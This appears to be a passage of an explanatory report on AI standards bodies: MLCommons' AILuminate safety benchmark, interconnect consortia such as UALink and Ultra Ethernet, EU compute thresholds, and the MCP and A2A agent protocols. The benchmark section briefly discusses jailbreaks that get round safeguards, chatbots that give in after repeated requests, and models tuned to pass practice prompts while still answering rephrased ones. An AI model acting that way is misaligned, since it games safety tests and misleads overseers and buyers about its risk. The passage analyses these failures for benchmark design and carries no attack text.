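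More than 125 members and affiliates support MLCommons, and only members and approved test partners may submit results for review. The firms that MLCommons tests therefore help to sustain it and choose the tests. This is tolerable for speed benchmarks because a chipmaker that proposed a test favoring its own product would have to convince its rivals. Safety benchmarks may lack this check, since all the developers might prefer an easier test.

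### What an AILuminate grade measures

MLCommons applied the same approach to safety with AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. Its working group included researchers from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven, people from civil society, and technical staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of its kind. The affiliations listed in the paper also include Google DeepMind, NASA and the European Commission's AI Office.

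While producing an earlier version, 0.5, the developers found serious problems that could have given users a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). The list of problems grew into BenchRisk, a catalogue of ways benchmarks fail, including some that had no known remedy.

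AILuminate tests a chatbot with prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. A written assessment standard defines which answers are unacceptable, such as saying that a dangerous activity is categorically safe. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for developers to practise on and keeps others hidden for official tests.

People can't read every answer, so MLCommons now uses a tuned group of other AI models to judge whether each one breaks the standard. The judges' mistakes matter most when violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the judges miss a fifth of the bad answers and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the good ones. A chatbot that breaks the standard in 0.5 per cent of its answers would appear to do so in 1.4 per cent. One that does so in only 0.1 per cent would appear to do so in 1.1 per cent. The second chatbot is five times safer, but their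 scores are almost the same because most of the flagged answers in both cases are false alarms. The same problem affects any test for rare events.

The chatbot receives an overall grade and one for each hazard, on a scale of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good and Excellent. MLCommons explains that most grades depend on a comparison with two publicly available reference systems. If the references give unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of the prompts, a chatbot with the same rate will look ordinary. If a later edition uses safer references with a rate of 1 per cent, the same chatbot will look worse even though it has not changed. Buyers can use the grades to choose between products available at the same time, but can learn little from them about whether any product is safe enough.

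MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that a good grade means a system appears to carry no more risk than the references within the hazards tested, "not that it is risk free". The prompts are artificial, and each conversation has only one prompt and one answer. The test therefore can't detect a chatbot that refuses a request at first and gives in after ten messages.

Several frontier models received grades of Good or Very Good in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Every model tested became less safe when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark measures this drop using both text and pictures. AILuminate covers English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also describes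 work on tests for AI agents, which act through other software as well as answering questions.

### Tuned models, hidden prompts and rare failures

Members know MLPerf's tests months in advance and can tune their products to them. Some of this tuning is useful because customers who buy the same system can benefit from it. MLPerf therefore separates systems that customers can already buy or rent from previews and research projects. A firm that enters a preview must later submit the real product, and if the product is slower, MLCommons marks the earlier result as invalid. Tuning helps customers less if they train a different sort of model, which is one reason to keep replacing the tests.

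Tuning a model to the benchmark does more damage to a safety test than to a speed test. A chatbot might learn to refuse the practice prompts as worded but still answer the same requests when they are rephrased. The drop in safety scores under jailbreaks is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that developers tuned to AILuminate, since jailbreaks are meant to be harder. The main defence against tuning is to keep the test prompts hidden.

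But outsiders can't tell whether the hidden prompts are fair, or whether a member firm has seen them. OpenAI and the independent auditor could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public. MLPerf's solution, inspection by rivals, would fail here because developers would see the prompts meant to test their own models. MLCommons could instead give the full set to auditors who don't work for any developer. It could also compare each chatbot's results on the published and hidden prompts, if it drew both sets the same way. A chatbot that did much better on the published prompts would probably have trained on them. Outsiders would still have to trust MLCommons to some extent, but less than if all the prompts were secret.

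A grade based on percentages can also hide a rare but terrible answer. In a test with 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazards, one chatbot might give working instructions for a weapon five times and make no other mistake, while another makes only five mildly defamatory remarks. Both would have broken the standard in 0.04 per cent of their answers. The separate grades for each hazard would show where the failures were, but a buyer who looked only at the overall grade would miss the difference. MLCommons could cap the overall grade of any system that fails badly on the most serious hazards.

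A grade can only reflect failures that come up during testing. If a chatbot gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a million users would encounter it often. Developers need more focused tests for the worst dangers, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinates their work on these. MLCommons also can't hold back a model with a poor grade, whereas the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would test models before release.

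### The Appia Foundation and the risk of duplicated work

On 17 June 2026, the day after MLCommons published its training results, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications for checking whether AI products meet international standards. Its first members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Arm, Ericsson, Mastercard and Siemens. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* confirms that the company helped found Appia.

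Appia and MLCommons have different stated jobs. MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark grades a chatbot's answers to test questions. Appia plans to turn general standards, such as ISO's, into criteria that an assessor can check, and to let firms reuse the evidence. An AILuminate grade could be part of that evidence. The two will overlap if Appia's testing criteria define unacceptable answers differently from AILuminate's assessment standard. Developers would then have to pass two similar tests, and a buyer might see a model pass one and fail the other.

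Google and Microsoft have worked on AILuminate and joined Appia, so their staff could spot such a clash early. But no group has authority over both bodies as SA2 does over mobile network architecture. The number of bodies is also growing. OpenAI names eight other standards efforts it takes part in, and MLCommons isn't among them.

Reusing evidence could save a lot of work. Suppose a bank builds an assistant for loan applicants on OpenAI's model. If OpenAI has already shown that the model meets the relevant specifications, the bank needs to test only what it has added. But the bank may add new instructions, a memory and access to customer records, and the software around a model can affect its results. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed by 37 points when only that software changed. OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose the harness, tools and resources they used, which would help the bank judge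 how far its product differs from the system OpenAI tested. Appia's specifications will also have to define how large a difference invalidates the old evidence.

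## UALink, Ultra Ethernet and shared designs for AI hardware

When CoreWeave ran an MLPerf test on four times as many chips, training was only 2.7 times as fast. Communication probably explains part of the shortfall, because chips training one model together must keep exchanging results.

Suppose four chips each process a different part of the training text. At each step, every chip computes its own adjustment to each of the model's parameters. For one parameter, the adjustments might be +0.02, +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The chips average these and all apply the result, +0.02, because otherwise they would end up with four different models. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 400 billion such averages at every step. At two bytes per number, one chip's adjustments would take up 800 gigabytes, and a link running at 800 gigabits per second would take 8 seconds to send them.

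A model of that size doesn't fit in one chip's memory either, so engineers divide it among a group of chips. Each chip needs intermediate results from the others many times within a single step. Engineers try to keep this traffic inside the group, where the links are fastest, and use the slower network between groups for less frequent exchanges.

Keysight's *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header* (2026) describes the two kinds of connection. Scale-up links join the chips inside one compute unit, which is small and has a fixed layout. Scale-out networks join racks and larger blocks of machines, so they have to route data through many switches. In both, a chip waiting for data does no useful work. In clusters of tens of thousands of chips, the network determines how long a training job takes, according to the IETF's draft test procedure, *AI Fabric Bench* (2026).

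### The UALink Consortium

UALink is a design for scale-up links that lets a chip read or write another chip's memory with a short command, much as it would its own. AMD, Astera Labs, AWS, Cisco, Google, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft incorporated the UALink consortium in October 2024, according to a release from the chip-design firm Arteris. Most of them wanted an alternative to NVLink, the link Nvidia developed for its own chips.

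The UALink Consortium (2025) released UALink 1.0 in April 2025. It connects up to 1,024 accelerators, or AI chips. At the time, the consortium had more than 85 members, and Alibaba, Apple and Synopsys had joined its board.

Version 2.0 followed in April 2026 as four separate documents. One lets the network do some of the arithmetic, so a switch can add up the chips' results instead of forwarding each one. Another covers only the physical layer and the layer just above it. According to StorageNewsletter's *Ultra Accelerator Link Consortium Publishes Four Specifications*, the consortium separated these layers so that it could adopt faster links without changing the other documents. A proposal for a faster cable therefore no longer requires revisiting the rules on how chips address each other's memory.

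UALink products came more slowly than the specifications. *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* expected few UALink chips before late 2026 and commercial products in 2027. Marvell, which makes networking chips, had announced a custom UALink offering, and an AMD executive called such products essential to the future of AI. *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Marvell cancelled its native UALink switches in December 2026.

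Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, said that leading customers had moved from dedicated UALink switches to Ethernet, the common standard for wired networks. According to MarketBeat's *What Marvell Technology (MRVL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, the company has moved its UALink engineers to Ethernet but expects to support customers who send UALink messages over Ethernet equipment. AMD's MI455X chip works this way. Part of the UALink standard may therefore remain in use without the switches its designers had planned.

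Murphy's explanation probably accounts for most of Marvell's decision, but Nvidia's stake in the company may also have contributed. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in Marvell earlier in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia invests $2 billion in Marvell to deepen NVLink Fusion partnership*, and Nvidia gains if a rival to NVLink fails. However, Marvell moved its engineers to Ethernet, which also competes with NVLink inside the rack, and AMD had its own reasons to choose Ethernet.

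### The Ultra Ethernet Consortium

Ultra Ethernet is mainly for the network between groups. Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet* lists AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Eviden, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft as the founders of its consortium. The consortium operates under the Linux Foundation, decides by consensus and has more than 100 members. Its design goal is a network with a million endpoints.

Meanor (2025), in *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale*, announced the first version of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's specification in June 2025. Version 1.0 covers network cards, switches, optics and cables. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), an explanatory paper by the engineers who developed it, reports that version 1.0 took nearly two and a half years and ran to 562 pages. The latest version found is the consortium's *Ultra Ethernet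 Specification v1.0.2* (2026), dated 28 January.

RoCEv2, the older method for moving data between AI chips over Ethernet, usually sends each stream along a single path and works best if the network loses no packets. If packet 3 of 1,000 goes missing, the sender may have to resend everything from packet 3 onwards. Ultra Ethernet spreads the packets over many paths, lets them arrive out of order and resends only the missing one, so a busy or broken path causes less delay.

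Suppliers already sell equipment that uses parts of the design. In October 2026, the switch maker Arista announced scale-out racks that include Ultra Ethernet standards. A buyer can also adopt Ultra Ethernet gradually because it builds on networks that data centres already have, which was not possible with UALink's native switches.

### The Open Compute Project

Facebook, now Meta, started the Open Compute Project (OCP) in 2011 so that companies could share designs for data-centre equipment. Its members publish designs for racks, power supplies and switches, which any manufacturer can build. At OCP's October 2026 summit, for instance, Meta presented its first liquid-cooled network rack, which Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) describe in *OCP Summit 2026*.

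Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN) is OCP's project for scale-up links. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) describes it as an open technical forum for operators and vendors within OCP's networking project. AMD, Cisco, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the first participants, according to TechRadar's *Meta joins Nvidia, OpenAI, and AMD to launch Ethernet for Scale Up*. Converge Digest presents ESUN as part of a wider shift from proprietary links such as NVLink to open Ethernet designs.

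ESUN 1.0 appeared in February 2026, only four months after the launch. It was quick partly because it sets out what network operators require and reuses Ethernet for much of the rest. Its designers also removed the IP header, the label that routers use to direct data across large networks, because a group of chips with a fixed layout doesn't need it. The header takes at least 20 bytes. Ignoring other labels, that is almost a quarter of the total when a chip sends a 64-byte message, but only half a per cent when it sends 4,096 bytes. Chips in a group send many short messages, so removing the header cuts their traffic by more than it would if they sent the same data in long ones.

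Arista's ESUN racks hold up to 144 accelerators each and can link 1,024 across several racks. Arista designed them with AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and others. Cooney (2026) presents them as an alternative to NVLink in *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia's AI scale-up networking fabric*. The announcement does not show how well they perform in a customer's data centre.

### NVLink and its licensed form

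Nvidia controls the NVLink specification and sells the chips, switches and racks that use it. A GB300 rack connects 72 chips, each with 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to a talk by Nvidia (2025). The next generation, NVLink 6, doubles a rack's total bandwidth to 260 terabytes per second but still connects 72 chips, according to Nvidia.

| Design | Connects | Who controls it | Latest version | Size | Products in late 2026 |
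|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Chips in a group | Nvidia | NVLink 6 | 72 chips per rack | Widely deployed |
| UALink | Chips in a group | UALink Consortium | 2.0, April 2026 | 1,024 chips (version 1.0) | Marvell's native switches cancelled, AMD uses it over Ethernet |
| ESUN | Chips in a group | OCP participants | 1.0, February 2026 | 1,024 chips in Arista's design | Arista racks announced |
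| Ultra Ethernet | Groups of chips | Ultra Ethernet Consortium | 1.0.2, January 2026 | Goal of a million endpoints | Parts in use in Arista's equipment |

The sizes aren't directly comparable. The figure for NVLink describes racks in use, while UALink's 1,024 is a limit written into a specification.

In May 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own processors to NVLink. Each system must include at least one Nvidia product, such as a processor or switch used alongside the company's own AI chip.

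Nvidia's list of NVLink Fusion partners includes Astera Labs, AWS, Intel and Synopsys, four of the twelve companies on UALink's board in April 2025. Nvidia says AWS plans to support NVLink Fusion from its Trainium4 chip onwards. These companies can support an open standard for the future and still sell products that work with the equipment customers already own. They also take a risk, because a partner that has designed its chip around NVLink would find it expensive to switch. Nvidia could then ask for more, as a patent owner can once a mobile standard that uses its patent has been frozen.

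### Where Nvidia joins and where it stays out

Suppose customers buy 100 racks a year and the market leader sells 80 of them. An open link would let customers mix chips from different makers. If this raised total sales to 120 racks but cut the leader's share to 60 per cent, the leader would sell 72 and its rivals' sales would rise from 20 to 48. This gives the rivals good reason to write the standard and the leader reason to stay away. The leader would gain only if it kept more than two thirds of the larger market.

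These numbers are invented, but they fit Nvidia's behaviour. Nvidia isn't on the board of UALink, whose members set out to replace NVLink. In the network between groups, customers already prefer Ethernet, and Nvidia sells Ethernet equipment too. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* reports that Nvidia's Ethernet line was far outselling its InfiniBand line, an older alternative. Nvidia can share standards there and still expect to win many sales. It also plans to write an open specification for pluggable optics with Cisco (2026).

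Nvidia's membership in ESUN is harder to explain this way, because ESUN competes with NVLink inside the rack. Nvidia may have joined to influence the design, to learn early what its customers want or to be ready if they choose Ethernet anyway. Membership doesn't oblige it to give up NVLink. A long member list is therefore weak evidence that a standard will succeed, and orders for products that use the standard are better evidence.

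### Overlapping designs and divided work

AMD, Cisco and Meta helped found the UALink Consortium, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium and ESUN. Their engineers can share information across the three groups, but UALink and ESUN developed different solutions to the same problem.

Efforts overlap more on the network between groups. Meta helped found the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, but in August 2026 it announced that it was opening its own transport protocol, MetaRoCE, through OCP (Meta, 2026). A transport protocol governs how data travels between machines and what happens when some is lost. Nvidia describes another, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which Microsoft and Oracle use in large data centres. OCP has published that specification too.

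A network-card maker might now have to support three open designs that all spread traffic over several paths and recover from failures. This duplicates work on a large scale, and no single body has the authority to stop it. Competition does let operators find out which design works best before the industry settles on one, but Meta and Nvidia each report results from their own systems. The IETF draft proposes vendor-neutral tests, though it covers Ultra Ethernet and the older RoCEv2 and would need extending to compare all three designs.

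UALink divided its work more clearly with DMTF, the body that maintains Redfish, a standard for managing servers. UALink needed a way to monitor and control its links, and it agreed to propose changes to Redfish rather than invent its own method. DMTF's members would review and publish the changes. DMTF's schedule had UALink proposing changes in November 2025, a public draft in December and UALink's comments in early 2026. The plan was to announce the alliance by December, but DMTF (2026) announced it on 12 February. Each body maintains one specification, and data-centre operators can manage UALink equipment with tools they already have.

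### The semiconductor roadmap

None of these bodies plans as far ahead as chipmakers once did. American companies began writing a shared roadmap in the early 1990s, and in 1998 the industry associations of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined them to create the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Engineers from competing firms and their suppliers predicted, for each of the next 15 years, how small a chip's features would need to be and what materials and machines this would require. They published a full edition every two years and coloured each requirement to show whether a solution existed, was known but unfinished, or was missing (red). Toolmakers and universities could see from the red entries where to direct research, and no chipmaker had to reveal how it planned to solve the problem. The roadmap worked while many firms needed the same machines at about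 the same time. Between about 2001 and 2016, the number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from around 20 to four, which is about as few as already develop frontier AI models. The remaining chipmakers could deal with suppliers directly and had less reason to share plans. Shrinking the features had also become harder and no longer served every kind of product. The last edition appeared in 2016, and a broader roadmap under the IEEE replaced it.

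### Compute as a number in a rule

Hardware standards settle how machines connect. Regulators also need to know how much calculation went into a model, because some rules apply only above a set amount. For most language models, a simple approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To process one, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

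For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example is 3.6 times that threshold. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission and, unless it rebutted the presumption, meet extra duties such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

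The Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers also allow a count based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run and their average speed. If 16,000 chips run for 65 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but averages 40 per cent of that, the total is again about 3.6 × 10²⁵. The guidelines accept estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure. That margin leaves the example above the threshold, but a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ could be on either side of it.

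The formula's result also depends on which parameters it includes. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, while counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The smaller figure is the better estimate because the formula is meant to count the operations the chips performed.

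### What a counting standard must settle

Suppose a developer abandons two training runs after 3 × 10²⁴ operations each, then completes a third with 6 × 10²⁴. The third run alone would fall below the European threshold, but the project's total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would cross it. A recital of the AI Act counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. The abandoned runs were meant to do that but may have added nothing to the released model. Leaving them out makes more sense for a rule about what a model can do, unless the developer reused their parameters or data.

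Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, can matter even more. If a large model with 2 trillion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, it uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on that text takes only 3.6 × 10²³. The recital explicitly includes synthetic data generation, which would raise the small model's total to about 23 times that. This closes a loophole, since the small model may have learned much of its ability from the large one. But if five small models train on the same text, a standard has to specify whether all the operations used to generate it count toward each model's total.

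In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. If it generates ten tokens for each one it learns from, generation takes 20 operations per parameter (2 per token) and learning takes 6, for a total of 26. A developer that counted only the tokens the model learned from would report 6 and miss more than three quarters of the work. The attempts are made to improve the model, so the recital's wording seems to include them all. The developer would then need records of everything the model generated during training, including discarded attempts.

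The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, argues for a consistent method of measuring training compute in its 2024 brief *Measuring Training Compute*. Developers' help is valuable because they know best what happens in a training run, but they also benefit from a narrow count, which keeps more models below the threshold. A regulator can use the industry's method but should decide for itself which compute to exclude.

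### Sharing the computers themselves

The UALink Consortium, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium and OCP share hardware designs, but no known coordination body divides computing capacity among competing frontier developers. Each developer builds its own data centres or rents capacity under private contracts. Public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource give researchers access to computers.

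Developers have little reason to set up a body for sharing computing time, because a company that gives a rival an hour on a cluster of 16,000 chips can't use that hour itself. Open cable designs are easier to share, since a company can keep using a design after a rival adopts it, and the cable may become cheaper.

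## MCP, A2A and shared protocols for AI agents

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies how AI applications exchange messages with outside tools and data sources. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets AI agents from different companies hand work to one another. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other competitors fund the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols.

MCP spread quickly. In July 2026, its main software kits had almost 500 million downloads a month, according to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million, after a fourfold increase that year. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but growth on this scale is hard to explain without many new products.

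### One exchange over MCP

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a dentist appointment to Friday. The assistant's application contains an MCP client, and the calendar company runs an MCP server. Under the version of July 2026, they exchange these messages:

1. The client connects over the web. Every request it sends includes the version of MCP it uses and the optional features it supports. If the server doesn't support that version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client tries again with one of those.
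2. The client requests a list of tools. The server returns, for example, "find event" and "move event", with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The reply also states how long the client may keep the list before requesting a new one.
3. The application gives the list to the model, which picks "move event" and fills in the appointment and the new date. The client sends this call to the server.
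4. The server moves the appointment and returns a result. The application passes it to the model, which writes a reply to the user.

Model Context Protocol versions are named by date. In an example in the draft specification, a client requests version 1900-01-01, and the server offers 2026-07-28 or 2025-11-25 instead.

Some calls need the user's consent. If a tool is about to delete three files, for example, the server can return a question instead of a result. The client asks the user, then resends the original call with the answer attached.

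### From Anthropic to the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 with three projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard file that gives coding agents instructions about a software project, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a framework for building agents. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the new body as a directed fund, so it has its own members and budget within the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that Block and Anthropic had decided one joint foundation would be stronger than two, and OpenAI soon joined them.

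Members' influence depends on what they pay. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists the fees below, which apply to firms that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Fee | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One for each of eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | One shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None listed |
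| Associate (non-profits, universities, governments) | Free | None |

The Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026, the foundation's *Governing Board* listed a representative from each of them except Block, and one from Shopify to represent the Gold members. David Nalley of AWS chairs the board.

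The board sets the budget and general direction. It has also appointed a technical committee, with one person from each Platinum member, to review new projects (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Membership grew from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 305 in October, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). By then, the foundation hosted ten projects, including new ones from Hugging Face and Alibaba.

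Each project has its own rules for technical decisions. MCP has two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who co-invented it, and Den Delimarsky. Six other core maintainers vote with them on changes. They include Nick Cooper of OpenAI, Paul Carleton of Anthropic and Clare Liguori of AWS, whose appointment Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April. The maintainers serve as individuals and keep their places if they change employers. The Model Context Protocol governance proposal lists preventing "capture by any single organization" as one reason for this rule.

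### From a proposal to a dated version

In July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a formal process for changing the specification. Anyone could submit a proposal and look for a maintainer to sponsor it. The current Model Context Protocol guidelines set stricter rules.

Suppose a programmer wants servers to report the price of a tool call before the client makes it. She first takes the idea to the working group responsible for that part of MCP. If the group agrees to sponsor it, she writes a proposal covering the need for the change, the exact wording, the alternatives she considered and anything it would break. She must also build a working prototype. A proposal without a sponsor goes dormant after 180 days, but she can revive it if she finds one later.

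The core maintainers then review the proposal and vote on it over seven days. It passes if more than half of them support it, which currently means five of eight, even if some are absent. If neither side reaches five votes, the proposal goes back to draft. If the programmer changes it substantially during the vote, the maintainers must review it and vote again.

After a proposal is accepted, the programmer adds the new text to the specification, and she or someone else writes conformance tests for it. Every statement about what a client or server must or should do needs a test or a recorded reason for not having one. For example, if the proposal requires every price to include a currency, a test should fail a server that sends only "5". The working group's representative checks all this, then marks the proposal final.

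Final proposals go into the next dated version. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog announced two versions a year, on the last Tuesdays of March and September.

| Time before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 months | Planning begins |
| 6 months | Core maintainers start reviewing proposals |
| 2½ months | Soft freeze: no new features, only fixes and clarifications |
| 1½ months | Test versions of the main software kits appear |
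| 1 month | Hard freeze: only critical fixes, each approved by a vote |

A proposal that isn't ready waits six months for the next version, much less time than a late feature waits in 3GPP. The first version on the new schedule is due on 30 March 2027. According to the roadmap by Model Context Protocol (2026), it replaces one planned for December 2026, a delay of about three months.

Under the Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy, a feature must remain available for at least twelve months after the first version that marks it as deprecated, meaning due for removal. Three features were deprecated on 28 July 2026, including one that lets a server use the client's model to generate text. The earliest regular version that could drop them is due in September 2027. If attackers are already exploiting a feature and nobody can fix it in place, the period can be as short as 90 days.

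The maintainers wrote this policy after some abrupt changes. The March 2025 version let a client send several requests in one message, and the next version removed the feature less than three months later, with no warning period. Keeping every old feature also takes work, and large companies that use MCP complained to the maintainers about having to support old versions indefinitely. The policy still has a gap, because a programmer who rarely updates a software kit could go straight from a release with no warning to one without the feature.

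### The removal of sessions in July 2026

The largest change so far was to how each exchange starts. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) describes the earlier procedure, in which a client sent an initialisation request, waited for the server's reply and then confirmed that it was ready. For connections over the web, the server also issued a session number, which the client had to include in every later request.

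This worked well when one application, such as Claude Desktop, communicated with a program on the same computer, which is what Anthropic designed MCP for (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Busy web services had more trouble with it. Suppose a calendar company runs three copies of its server. Copy A opens a session, but the client's next request reaches copy B, which has no record of the session. The company would have to send every request in a session to the same copy, or build a shared store of sessions that all three could read.

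The July version removed the opening exchange and the session number. Each request now contains everything a server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep data between requests can return a label for it. For example, a shop's tool creates a basket and returns its number, which the model includes when it adds an item.

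The new version let some companies add a feature they couldn't offer before. Supabase, a database company, already ran its server without sessions and couldn't easily ask users to confirm an action halfway through a call. It can now ask before it deletes data or creates a project that costs money.

Others had to rewrite working products. Servers that used the session number to track a customer's work needed another method. Developers who had built on the experimental feature for long-running tasks, introduced in November 2025, had to move to a different design. The error code for a missing file changed from −32002 to −32602, so clients that checked for the old code had to check for the new one. PPC Land (2026) reported that advertising-technology firms had to rebuild their agent servers.

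The maintainers froze the text on 21 May and published the final version on 28 July, which gave programmers almost ten weeks to test it. Model Context Protocol's *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release* (2025) had promised 14 days for the previous version. A server can support both old and new clients, but its owner then has to maintain both methods. The same release introduced a twelve-month notice period, but this didn't protect sessions. The software company Zuplo points out that the maintainers deleted sessions without first marking them as deprecated. The maintainers described this as a clean break and don't expect to repeat it.

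The maintainers gave more notice for a change to authorisation, the process by which a user lets an assistant read, say, a private calendar. The calendar company needs to know which application is asking. Programmers usually register an application by hand, but MCP connects clients and servers whose owners may never have dealt with each other. Under MCP's older method, the application registers itself automatically when it connects. Under the new method, it publishes a description of itself at a web address, where the calendar company can check it. The older method still works, but the maintainers will remove it in a later version.

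### A2A and the protocols it overlaps with

IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, and Google launched A2A a month later. Both specified how one agent passes work to another. Without a merger, a company that wanted its agent to work with everyone else's would have had to support both.

IBM gave ACP to the Linux Foundation within weeks, and the foundation took over A2A that June (Linux Foundation, 2025). In August the two teams agreed to combine their work (Blair and Segal, 2025, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*). IBM's developers moved to A2A, made their old code repository read-only and published a migration guide. ACP was then five months old, so few products can have depended on it, and a merger two years later would have taken much more work.

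An agent that uses A2A publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it. A travel agent, for example, could read an airline's card, send the airline's agent a request to change a flight and receive the new booking. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, an agent's owner has been able to sign the card so that others can detect a forgery. In August, the Agentic AI Foundation announced in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that A2A had moved into the foundation. It also said that Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps.

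The Linux Foundation describes A2A and MCP as complementary, with A2A connecting agents to each other and MCP connecting an agent to its tools. But they can overlap. The airline could offer its agent as a tool on an MCP server, and MCP's extension for long-running tasks would let the travel agent check later whether the booking had changed. The airline might end up supporting both. The two protocols now share a foundation but have separate maintainers, so neither group can require the other to drop a feature.

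OpenAI and Anthropic avoided one such split. OpenAI had a software kit for showing forms and charts inside a conversation, and a community project called MCP-UI did much the same. The two companies combined these approaches in MCP Apps, which launched in January 2026 and works in both ChatGPT and Claude. A programmer can build a seat map for an airline once and show it in either assistant. Nalley credits the move to a neutral foundation for making this possible. That is plausible, but the companies also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because few programmers want to build the same screen twice.

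Duplication can arise within MCP too. The November roadmap warns that different working groups have produced three ways for a server to indicate that it hasn't finished a job. If each has its own rules for cancelling the job, a client needs three sets of code to support one cancel button. The roadmap assigns two working groups to make the methods work together.

### Rival protocols for purchases

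Companies have also developed several protocols for agents that spend money. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. OpenAI and the payments firm Stripe followed that month with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October. Google and PayPal are using AP2 with A2A. A shopping agent and a shop's agent discuss products and prices over A2A, and AP2 handles payment authorisation.

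The Agentic AI Foundation has not merged these protocols, and none of the ten projects it listed in October was a payment protocol (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation says it does have a working group on commerce, and that its members include American Express, Worldpay, Shopify and, since May, Stripe. These companies therefore have a place to negotiate.

The protocols are partly for different jobs. Visa's helps a shop tell a trusted agent from a malicious program, while the one from OpenAI and Stripe covers the checkout, so a shop could use both. Where they compete, the choice of protocol can affect who earns or loses money. Suppose an agent orders ten pairs of shoes when its user wanted one. One protocol's rules might make the agent's developer responsible because of the user's signed instruction, while another's might make the shop refund the money because it accepted the order.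 A firm that processes payments also earns a fee on each purchase, so it has a reason to prefer a protocol that sends purchases through its system. IBM gave up much less when it abandoned ACP for A2A, since neither protocol charged for messages between agents.

### Why rivals agreed on MCP

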